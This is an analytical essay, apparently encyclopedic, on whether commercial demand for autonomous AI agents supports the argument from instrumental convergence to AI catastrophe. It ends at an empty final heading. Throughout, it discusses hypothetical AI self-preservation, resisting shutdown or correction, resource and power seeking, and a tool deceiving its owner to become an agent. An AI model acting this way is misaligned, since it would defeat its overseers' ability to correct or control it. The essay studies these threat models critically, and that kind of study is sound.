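# Economic pressure to build AI agents and the argument from instrumental convergence

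## The old argument and the two routes to its first premise

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have used this thesis to argue that advanced AI could end in catastrophe. They argue that AI systems will pursue goals over long periods and that, because power helps with almost any goal, the systems will tend to take power away from people. This argument requires some reason to think that advanced AI will pursue goals in the first place. Early proponents cited results in decision theory that they took to show that any sufficiently capable system must behave as if it pursues goals. Many critics find those results unconvincing, but a good number of them still expect companies to build AI that works toward goals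 for hours or days with little supervision, because customers will pay for it.

A critic of the old argument might believe that a machine could be brilliant and have no aims, but still expect people to deliberately build machines that pursue goals. They might predict that firms will sell software that accepts an instruction such as "cut our computing bill by a third" and works on it for a week, rewriting code and bargaining with suppliers. How much of the old argument this critic has accepted depends on the argument's premises and what supports each of them.

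### Tools and agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave the debate its standard contrast between a tool and an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that hoped to work out safe goals for superintelligent machines. His example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores many routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or go another way. Nothing in the program's design gives it a reason to trick the driver.

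Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. In both, the machine first calculates from the existing data which action A would most increase some quantity P. A tool then summarizes the calculation for a person, including A's likely side effects and the alternatives to it, while an agent executes A. All the intelligence can be in the shared step, so on this view a machine could be arbitrarily intelligent and still leave every action to people. Karnofsky thought people should expect advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since practically all software at the time could run as one and usually did.

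A tool AI gives answers or plans and leaves every action to a person, while an agent chooses and carries out a series of actions itself to complete a task. An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it picks actions for their expected effect on some outcome and keeps doing so in situations nobody prepared it for. A travel program that books a flight through a fixed script of clicks is hardly goal-directed, but one that looks up trains when it finds the flight full is more so. An agent is long-horizon if it plans over many steps or a long time, or if its trainers reward it over a similar span, so that early actions are valued by their later results.

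### Why different goals call for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the early case that agents with harmless goals could behave harmfully. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) described "drives", tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. The best-known illustration is a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. A robot that is off plays no chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very badly by the robot's own measure. More energy, matter and computing time allow more chess, or better chess. The robot needs neither malice nor a fear of death to behave this way. In *The Basic AI Drives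 in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, while adult audiences had argued vehemently against it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the observation into a general thesis. He defined an intermediate goal as convergent if reaching it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such goals. His examples were self-preservation, protection of one's final goals against alteration, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The argument for self-preservation applies only if the final goal extends some way into the future. An agent with such a goal can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if the agent doesn't value its own existence.

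Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which people with all sorts of aims do every year. Hardly anyone has an urge to file, but failing to do so causes trouble that gets in the way of most other things a person might want.

Bostrom argues that a modest final goal does not guarantee modest behavior. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could make them, count them repeatedly, and then acquire more resources to keep checking. Each check would add less assurance than the one before, but it would still add some, so an agent with no better use for its time and nothing to lose by checking would continue. Here the thesis starts to become a claim about power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping resources, options or influence beyond what an agent's principals (the people it works for) allow. But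 Bostrom's example assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and a less single-minded agent might stop at 32 paperclips.

### The coherence argument

To maximize expected utility is to follow a particular rule of choice. The research group AI Impacts gives a plain account of it in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021). The agent assigns each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*) for how good it is. It estimates the probability P(*o* | *a*) of each outcome given each available action *a*. Then it takes the action with the highest average value, weighted by probability:

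EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Suppose the paperclip agent assigns an outcome a utility of 1 if 32 sound paperclips exist and 0 if they do not. Its expected utility is then the probability of success. If one more inspection, with repairs where needed, would raise that probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991, inspecting has a higher expected utility than stopping.

Few people or machines consciously follow this rule. The coherence argument is that a capable system must act as if it did, since otherwise it accepts losses it could have avoided. The usual demonstration is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. They start with A and pay a trader $1 to swap it for C, then $1 to swap C for B, then $1 to swap B for A. Each swap was an improvement by their own preferences, yet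 they hold A again and are $3 poorer, and the trader can start another round.

The circular preferences violate transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Expected utility theory adds three more conditions. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Continuity requires that a small enough shift in the probabilities does not reverse a strict preference. Independence requires that mixing both options with the same chance of some third thing does not change the preference between them. An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as though it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson (2022) gives the most extensive defense of the conditions, using a money pump to argue for completeness and then relying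 on completeness to argue for the rest.

Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. Markets and natural selection select against only those irrational habits that a competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself could find and remove in advance every weakness that anyone might exploit, so long as the repair did not take too many resources. This process ends in a rational economic agent with a clearly defined utility function, which will guard its goals, protect itself and gather resources. This early version used the coherence argument to argue that such systems would seek goals, and instrumental convergence to argue that they would be dangerous.

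The pressure toward coherence may be weak. According to AI Impacts, a system would change itself for this reason only if it detected the inconsistency, faced a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, responded by trying to become consistent, and could alter its own preferences. Bostrom had already granted a related point about inconsistent beliefs, which also expose an agent to money pumps. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by leaving some of these beliefs alone, and it avoids the effort of fixing them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function.

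The coherence argument also leaves open where preferences come from. It applies only to systems that already have preferences of some kind, which a tool may lack. Karnofsky complained that Omohundro's paper took such preferences for granted, since it defined an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world".

### Three premises

In its shortest form, the argument for catastrophe runs as follows:

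1. Advanced AI will consist of long-horizon, goal-directed agents.
2. Such agents have reason to seek power under most of the goals they might have.
3. They will act on that reason in ways that people cannot correct.

Longer versions of the argument divide the same material into more premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses six. The first two correspond to the premise about agents: it will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes and executes plans, and understands how power over people would affect those plans; and there will be strong incentives to build it. The other four are that building such systems so that they do not seek power will be much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; that some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that does great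 damage; that the problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and that this loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six holding by 2070 at about 5 percent in April 2021, and at more than 10 percent in May 2022.

An agent can have a reason to seek power and not act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's thesis moves from a claim about goals (power would help to achieve many of them) to a claim about agents (many of them will pursue power). The second does not follow from the first, because an agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice some of them for power. Money would serve many of Thorstad's aims, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of regard for other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Catastrophe requires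 even more, namely agents that pursue power so far that humanity would never recover control if they succeeded. Someone can therefore accept the first two premises and still find the third implausible.

### Capability or choice

There are two routes to the first premise, that advanced AI will consist of long-horizon, goal-directed agents. On the coherence route, sufficient capability makes any system act as a maximizer, whatever its builders intend. On the economic route, people choose to build agents because they are more useful and profitable than tools. The premise then depends on what customers, investors and armies want and on what the law permits, and a change in either could make it false.

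The economic route is nearly as old as the debate. Karnofsky considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He answered that, even if this were true, the sensible response would be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, rather than a theory of safe goals, since a programmer reckless enough to launch an unsafe agent in a race would be unlikely to apply such a theory. Gwern later replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would beat tools on intelligence as well as on profit.

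Recent statements of the argument rely heavily on incentives, and the reasoning in the three examples here does not mention money pumps. Carlsmith made incentives a separate premise and aimed to avoid relying on models of utility maximization. In *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours bases its case for expecting AI systems with long-term goals almost entirely on the value of long tasks. A system that can do ten minutes of a software engineer's work is somewhat useful, one that can do two hours is better, and one that can do several weeks or months could contribute significantly to commercial software. Longer tasks require longer plans, which involve intermediate goals, just as a driver going to another city must first buy fuel. In *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, Linch (2026) compares an AI that gives superb advice on running a factory with a more valuable one that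 runs the factory itself, including logistics, layout, hiring and firing.

Some proponents use both kinds of support. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this. It adds that the laboratories are building agents anyway because it makes business sense. The claim about training is separate from the coherence argument, though in both cases AIs become goal-seeking without developers having to intend it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists economic value, training and coherence as three separate grounds for expecting goal-directed AI, so refuting one of them does not refute the premise.

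This is the basis of the concession claim, which is that optimists who expect profitable autonomous agents have accepted the old argument's first premise by the economic route, even though they reject the coherence argument for it. Optimists here are writers who reject the classical arguments for AI takeover and think takeover is unlikely. The claim is only about the first premise. An optimist can accept that firms will fill the economy with agents but deny that those agents would have much reason to seek power, or hold that people would notice and correct the ones that tried.

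Even the first step may concede less than it seems to, because Grace warns that the goal-directedness buyers reward need not be the kind that leads a system to seize every opportunity. A utility maximizer has reason to take any worthwhile opportunity that serves its goal, including strange ones. Grace imagines an AI that works to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts, plans and thinks about the company's comparative advantage, but never considers manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because its designers did not build it to behave that way. This system would be an agent, and could have a long horizon. Whether it would have the reasons for seeking power that Omohundro and Bostrom described depends on how far it searches for new ways to reach its goal, and we can't infer that from the size of the market for agents.

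## The case that competition turns tools into agents

Other writers think the market will reward the goal-directedness that Grace's imagined Walmart manager lacks. They expect competition to push developers from systems that advise to systems that act, and then to systems that pursue a result despite any obstacle. They see the first step in the industry's announcements. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting in January 2025 that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and xAI soon proclaimed an age of agents. These writers think an old prediction has come true, and they expect the danger associated with it to follow.

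### The human bottleneck

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the most detailed version of the economic case. It starts from Amdahl's law, the rule that as one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time.

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, 9 for the work and 1 for a colleague's review. Skipping the review would save only a tenth of the time. Now suppose an AI system does the work 90 times faster, in 6 minutes. The job then takes 1.1 hours, and review accounts for 91 percent of that. A faster AI would hardly help, since even an instantaneous one would leave an hour of review. Dropping the review would cut the job to 6 minutes, making it 11 times faster.

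More generally, if review takes a fraction *r* of the original time and the AI does the rest *s* times faster, dropping the review multiplies the speed by

1 + *r* × *s* / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 90, this is 11. If the AI becomes ten times faster still, it is 101. Each improvement in the AI therefore increases what a firm loses by keeping a person involved. Eventually, Gwern argues, a firm may do better to replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects but faster or cheaper. High-frequency trading has already moved far in this direction. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the software can make the firm more than twice as fast, so profitable firms keep few people in the loop. Gwern was therefore not surprised by the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted while its staff tried to work out what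 had gone wrong.

Reviewers also contribute less as the AI improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. Gwern reports that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Military practice has moved in the same direction. American officials had insisted that people would always control lethal drones, but by 2019 Pentagon papers discussed autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards.

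An agent can also replace a tool whose output nobody was reviewing. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It switched to a system that used reinforcement learning, trying actions and strengthening those that led to reward. The project's lead author called it the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and explained that the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations.

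The bottleneck calculation counts time but leaves out the cost of mistakes. If a review costs $100 and one review in 50 catches a $10,000 mistake, each review prevents $200 in losses on average, so a sensible firm will keep reviewing however fast the AI becomes. The firm can also check only a sample of the jobs, or run many at once so that one slow review doesn't delay the rest. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure will always be there. This seems right. The calculation gives good reason to expect agents in work where errors are cheap or easy to reverse, but much less where one error can ruin the firm.

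### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern also argues that agents think better than tools, and regards this as the more important half of the argument. If tools thought better, some buyers would put up with the delay. An agent's advantage comes from its ability to make choices. While working out an answer, it can decide which parts of the input to examine closely and how long to keep computing. During training, it can pick the examples it will learn most from. It can also search for better designs for itself and run experiments to get data that nobody has yet collected.

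Choosing one's own data can greatly reduce how much is needed. For example, a material might melt anywhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. To find its melting point to within one degree, someone who tests temperatures at random will need on the order of a thousand tests, while someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range will need ten. In problems of this type, the number of tests falls from proportional to 1/ε to proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

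Some useful data do not exist until a system acts. A record of a robot arm's random movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could not learn to grip by studying only that record. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which produced positions that no human game had reached.

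Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always match tools. An agent can limit itself to communicating, as a tool does, and it can do better than the tool when other actions would help.

The proof relies on the fact that the best member of a large set is at least as good as the best member of any smaller set inside it. But developers get whichever agent their training produces on a limited budget, which may not be the best possible one. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the early losses. He also grants that agents can need much more computing power to train, and sometimes more data, and he claims they perform better only in the long run, so a tool could be ahead in any particular year. The proof also ranks systems only by how well they do the task. An agent that deletes a customer's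 records along the way ranks no lower unless the score counts such damage.

This half of the essay gives weaker support to the premise that advanced AI will consist of long-horizon agents. A tool can make most of the choices Gwern describes. A program that chooses to examine one corner of an X-ray twice still leaves the diagnosis and treatment to a doctor. AlphaGo learned by acting, but its owners could have it display the move it selects and let a person decide where to place the stone. The essay therefore makes a strong case for training systems through choice and feedback, but a weaker one for letting the finished systems act in the world. The case for letting them act is strongest for questions that only a long series of experiments can answer, because a person who has to approve each experiment becomes the bottleneck again.

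Gwern doubts that the line between tools and agents holds up in commercial use, and uses Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, to show why. The app only displays routes, but drivers who follow them change the traffic, their phones report the new conditions, and Google presumably keeps testing variations to see which ones increase usage. Gwern calls the whole arrangement a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. A good part of the goal-seeking comes from Google's employees, who choose what to test and keep, but the example still shows how a firm can make a tool more like an agent without the user noticing.

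### A plan that uses the planner

In *Tools want to become agents*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its owner controls. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone on the owner's staff. For almost any goal, then, the best plan could be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". A less explicit plan could involve copying the software into another program, or getting people to consult the AI constantly and always do what it recommends.

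Readers of the post objected that a tool has no default urge to act. One suggested that a tool told to make a million paperclips and stop would not turn itself into an agent that makes paperclips forever, since such an agent would not stop. Another participant answered that even a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can suggest one that turns it into an agent.

If the tool reports its plan accurately, a person still decides whether to adopt it. Armstrong's argument then becomes a special case of the economic one, in which the owner builds an agent because the best available adviser recommended it. Armstrong also writes that the tool might mislead its owner in order to become an agent, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. But a system that only ranks plans need not have a preference about whether anyone carries them out, so a motive to deceive would have to come from something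 other than the ranking. One commenter raised the more ordinary problem of how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small change seems like a good idea at the time.

### Drive as a by-product of training

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training itself makes AIs more driven. Their claim rests on reasoning from Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Language models at the time were poor at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and they also showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares considered these more or less the same fact. A long task in a complicated world runs into unforeseen obstacles. A system that turns to something new at each obstacle will rarely finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target.

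Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this observable persistence, whatever happens inside the machine. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

*The Road to Wanting*, another page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how such persistence could arise without anyone intending it. A driver who has learned the street map can plan routes they have never driven, while one who has memorized a list of turns can make only one trip. Natural selection has favored the same kind of flexibility. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre kept moving a cricket away from a digger wasp's burrow while the wasp was inside checking it, and the wasp repeated its routine some forty times.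 A wasp from another colony dragged the cricket straight in after only two or three repetitions. Even a little planning helps, so success at varied tasks can reinforce it gradually.

*The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gives two reasons to expect goal-directed AI. One is commercial demand. The other, which MIRI calls the "deeper reason", is that solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. MIRI's example is the leading chess program, Stockfish, which never goes easy on an opponent and changes its plans at once when the opponent blocks them.

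Soares admits that the point seems almost tautological to him. That makes it hard to deny but also limits what follows from it. If wanting something means reaching it despite obstacles, an agent that completes a week's work wants to complete it, and an optimist can accept this and remain optimistic. Persistence is also separate from the breadth of search that Grace asked about. Stockfish would win more games on a faster computer, but it never tries to get one, because it considers only chess moves. An office agent considers a much wider range of actions, and renting another computer may be a routine one, so Stockfish's harmlessness gives little reassurance about office agents.

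The persistence may also come from outside the model. A short program can prompt a language model for the next step, carry it out, feed the result back, and repeat until the job is done. The combined system keeps working toward its goal even if the model only answers questions, and an engineer can read and change the loop that drives it.

Alec Harris gives a more specific account of how drive could enter the model itself in *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of text. The training procedure treats everything before that word as fixed. When a model predicts the last page of a detective story, training does not reward it for anything that would have made the first page a better guide to the ending, or for acquiring more computers. Harris, following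 earlier writers, calls such a model a simulator and describes it as blind to consequences. It may imitate a power-hungry character, but power does not help it predict text.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards each action according to how much it contributed to the final result. Harris expects models to choose actions more for their consequences as developers spend a larger share of computing power on reinforcement learning, train on longer tasks, and train on tasks that demand more general problem-solving. Longer tasks leave room for an action's later effects, which hardly matter in short ones, so training begins to reward steps that only open up options. The early signs of this could be quite harmless, such as an agent that begins a job by logging in to a server it will need later.

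Harris thinks imitation will hold this tendency back for a while. Pretraining comes first and seems to shape a model more strongly than later training does, and a decent, helpful character probably does little harm to a model's performance in mathematics. But Harris expects developers to train models until this protection is gone. The leading laboratory might train its models on long tasks to speed up its own AI research. If it refrains, it might lose its lead to a rival that trains this way, or it might ask governments to restrain everyone else and get restrictions that are too weak.

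The weakest step in this account is the inference that rewarding actions for their consequences produces a system that chooses actions for their consequences. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before the reward, which could be a habit such as reading the error message before changing the code. Habits fail when tasks vary enough, as the example of the driver with the map illustrates, so the account depends mostly on Harris's point about general problem-solving. Training also credits an action only for effects that affect the score for that task, so an agent gets no reward now for acquiring resources that would be useful next month. When Harris writes that such systems will seek power because of instrumental convergence, he relies on the second premise of the old argument without adding support for it.

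### Where the intelligence comes from

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts much of this but reaches a different conclusion. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he points out that he is far weaker than a champion strongwoman, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is. Strength can belong to a system rather than to an individual, and Barak thinks intelligence can too. He compares a pretrained model to the forklift, because a person or an AI agent can use the model's intelligence without the model being an agent itself.

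Barak replied to Gwern in the discussion below the post. He disagreed about where agents' intelligence would come from, but he did not deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, and he did not insist on keeping people in the loop. He thought it would be hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than prediction on a fixed body of data, because a model cannot take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward at each one. He described GPT-3.5 as a forklift, which had used 99.9 percent of the computing power, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Since many agents can share one forklift, Barak thought a world of many agents with competing aims was more likely than one with a single dominant AI, though he added that it might not be any safer.

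So Barak accepts the economic half of Gwern's case and disputes the half about intelligence. His reply doesn't affect the first premise, because a forklift with an adapter is still an agent if it chooses and carries out actions. But it does matter for how such an agent would behave. If the adapter is thin, most of the agent's habits come from imitating people, and the buffer that Harris describes is large.

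The adapter takes much more computing power than it did in 2023. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip and AI industries, reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (June 2025) that laboratories generally still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. Its later report *RL Environments and RL for Science* said that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement had come from the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on a growing scale. A marketing blog, Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computing power for reinforcement learning on its model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Barak's figure of 99.9 percent cannot be right for a model like that.

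His broader claim is harder to settle, because computing power is a poor measure of learning. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every word it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words before it gets a single score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more computing power on each answer. Epoch warns that the data behind such estimates are thin. Several of OpenAI's flagship models shared one pretrained model, the "forklift" in Barak's analogy, as he would expect. But performance kept rising while that pretrained model stayed the same, so the gains came from the part he considered light.

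The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with Barak about the source of today's abilities but still expects catastrophe. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to pretraining. One reader objected that the growing share of reinforcement learning should make him less certain. Byrnes thinks only two ways for AI to accomplish impressive things work in practice, imitating people and searching for actions that bring about a desired future. He thinks present models are not ruthless because they imitate people. But he also sees a "quadrillion-dollar" market for AI that can open up whole new sciences and industries, as humanity has done over the centuries. He therefore expects developers either to strengthen the searching part of language models or to replace them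 with a kind of AI that depends on it. He had already argued in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning and that many of the reasons to feel good about language models apply less than they used to.

Byrnes therefore thinks the market selects the training method as well as the product. His argument depends on the claim that AI cannot get far beyond what people already know by imitating them. A commenter answered that people invent things, so a very good imitation of people would too. The commenter also suggested that optimists might expect agents built on human imitation to keep humanlike goals even as they learn to plan.

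### What the optimists are said to have granted

A reviewer of Soares's post explained its main point by contrasting two reactions to the fact that language models do not try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own. People who discuss the risk of catastrophe are relieved, while investors are disappointed and pay engineers to fix it. Each time the engineers succeed, there is less reason for relief. Writers in this camp conclude that an optimist who forecasts dependable autonomous workers has also forecast the trait that makes them dangerous. MIRI argues that the persistence that gets an agent through a long project will also lead it to treat people who interfere as obstacles.

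This conclusion goes well beyond the first premise, partly because it requires agents to end up with goals their developers did not intend. Soares believes they will, and compares them to humans, who evolved under pressure to leave descendants and then invented birth control. But he says he gives even less argument for this than for the link between long tasks and wanting. Commercial pressure does not explain why agents would develop unintended goals, since customers pay for agents that do what they ask.

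The conclusion also requires that none of the agent's other goals will stop it from resisting correction or shutdown. The reviewer of Soares's post considered this far from certain. An agent might care more about acting with integrity than about finishing its task. Developers might also find a way to make an agent persistent without betraying them ever looking attractive to it, even in unfamiliar situations, though the reviewer doubted that this would be easy. The reviewer also suggested that people could decline to build autonomous long-horizon agents and keep a human in the loop. That would stop the first premise from coming true, but it would sacrifice more speed as the AI improved.

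## Critics of the coherence argument who expect agents anyway

The coherence argument implied that highly capable AI must have goals, so people couldn't have it without building goal-directed agents. Rohin Shah disputed this in a series of essays in 2018 and 2019, but he also thought that people would probably build goal-directed AI anyway. He is the clearest example of a writer who rejects the coherence argument for the first premise but accepts the economic one.

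### A utility function for twitching

Shah's objection relies on a construction that works for any policy, where a policy is a complete rule for what an agent does after any history of observations and actions. Take a policy π, however pointless, and define a utility function over whole histories *h*:

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π would choose at that point, and 0 otherwise.

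An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 no matter what happens around it. Since no agent can get more than 1, π maximizes expected utility.

Suppose a robot lies on the floor and twitches left, right and left again. The robot perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the seven other possible sequences of three twitches. One reader objected that such a robot could still be a threat, because it might seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent machine trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous. But his robot could be a random number generator connected to some motors, which isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, an observer can credit it with a utility function that assigns 1 to breaking down at that moment.

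The construction refutes an inference that Shah used to hear often. People assumed that superintelligent agents would follow the principles of rationality, and concluded that these agents would maximize expected utility and therefore seek survival and resources. The last step fails because every possible behavior, including twitching, maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

Shah also reasoned that a sound argument for AI risk should still work in a world without chance, where an AI can predict everything perfectly. In that world most of the conditions of expected utility theory don't apply, which leaves little except transitivity, the condition that a machine which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Shah found it absurd that anyone could derive a catastrophe from that.

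Money pumps don't show that coherence requires goal-directed behavior, because whether someone has lost anything depends on what they wanted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveler ends up poorer and back where they started, but they wanted the trip.

Shah's objection leaves expected utility theory intact as an account of how something with goals should choose. Shah also expects that a system built with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. He readily agreed that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about people and their reasons for building machines, and no theorem about rational choice can establish it.

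In a later discussion of the essay, one participant objected that training removes such odd preferences in practice, because a process that grades a system on later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that keep returning to where they started. Another replied that this supplies the step Shah had found missing from the argument. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have preferences about outcomes, so the argument needs a reason to expect such preferences. Training on outcomes could be one reason, and commercial demand could be another, since it affects what developers train for.

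### Five reasons to build goal-directed AI

Shah considered five such reasons in his next essay. The simplest is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this shows only that a person and an AI together should work toward a goal. If the AI is much more intelligent, it is probably best to delegate almost every decision to it, and it may then look mostly goal-directed. But the few decisions the person keeps could make a difference. For example, the person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only until the evening. Shah thought that even planning over one day would probably be unsafe if it were very powerful.

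Goal-directed systems can also find methods that no person has thought of, as AlphaGo did with move 37. Shah considered this a good argument, because pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. He still thought it was worth looking for other ways. An AI might learn to reason as people do and then reason for much longer than any person could. Or it might remain uncertain about its goal and ask for clarification when the options differ greatly.

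Progress in reinforcement learning is a third reason to expect agents. Shah guessed in 2019 that this was the method most likely to take AI past human performance, and its mathematics describes an agent that maximizes its reward over all future time. But he noted that the agents of the day mostly repeated behavior that had worked before and generally failed in situations unlike their training. They also trained in episodes, and because training gives no credit for gains after an episode ends, he expected them to pursue results only within it. Some jobs, such as running a company, would need very long episodes. Learning to be a chief executive by trial and error would take many complete careers, which Shah thought impractical. He concluded that an AI executive would require some other method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

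Later developments have weakened this reply more than the others. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned a great deal from text, so a model can begin a long task with much of the relevant knowledge. About a year after the essays, Shah said that he had underrated deep reinforcement learning as a path to general AI. This made him think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he did not consider it clear that reinforcement learning leads to such systems.

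Shah gave the remaining two reasons little weight. One was that humans, and perhaps some animals, are both intelligent and goal-directed. Shah considered this close to a sample of one. Evolution produced all of these minds, including those of octopuses, through a fairly crude blind search, and developers can use other methods. The other reason, which some people had argued, was that goal-directed systems are easier to predict. For example, anyone can predict that the world chess champion Magnus Carlsen will beat an amateur, even without being able to predict his moves. Shah answered that if goal-directed systems tend to cause catastrophes, making the catastrophe easier to predict is a poor reason to build one. He added that developers usually know much more about their system than its goal, and can use that knowledge to predict what it will do.

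The two reasons Shah found most persuasive both concern usefulness. People want to get things done, and an AI that pursues goals may do some of those things better than any person can. These reasons support the economic route, though Shah, unlike Gwern, said little about speed or labor costs.

### Likely but "not set in stone"

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah explains why it matters which argument supports the first premise. He thinks a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because of economic efficiency, but he calls this outcome "not set in stone". A sound coherence argument would have made it unavoidable, and safety researchers could then only try to instill the right goals. If goals instead depend on what people choose to build, researchers can also look for designs that do the same work without goals, and try to persuade developers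 to use them.

Shah sketched a few designs. One is an AI that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense. It would not stop its user from giving it a new task just so it could finish the old one, because it would understand that the user doesn't want that. Another is a corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. In a third design, Comprehensive AI Services, many limited systems share the work. One service might spend an hour making a plan, and a second would spend the next hour carrying out one step and leaving instructions for whatever comes after.

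A chain of such services could still pursue a goal for months. But developers need not train any single service on results beyond its own hour of work, so no service gains from acquiring resources for the distant future. Shah said he did not know how to build such systems, and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule them out.

These designs also show that Shah's distinction differs from Karnofsky's contrast between tools and agents. Shah thinks an AI can act in the world without being goal-directed, for example by imitating a person. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI safety, doubted this because predicting what a person with a goal would do in a new situation seems to require the same sort of reasoning about how to reach the goal. Shah answered with the case of an assistant that works toward X because its employer does, and switches to Y when the employer switches.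 Such an assistant was never really aiming at X, and it would lack some of the usual reasons to protect itself or its current goal. Shah conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for what he had in mind, which was closer to having those reasons for self-protection or goal protection.

When Shah expects commercial pressure to produce goal-directed AI, he means more than that companies will sell software that carries out tasks. Many of the industry's forecasts might come true without what worried him if companies used agents that took their aims from staff and dropped those aims on request.

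### Competition and the alternatives

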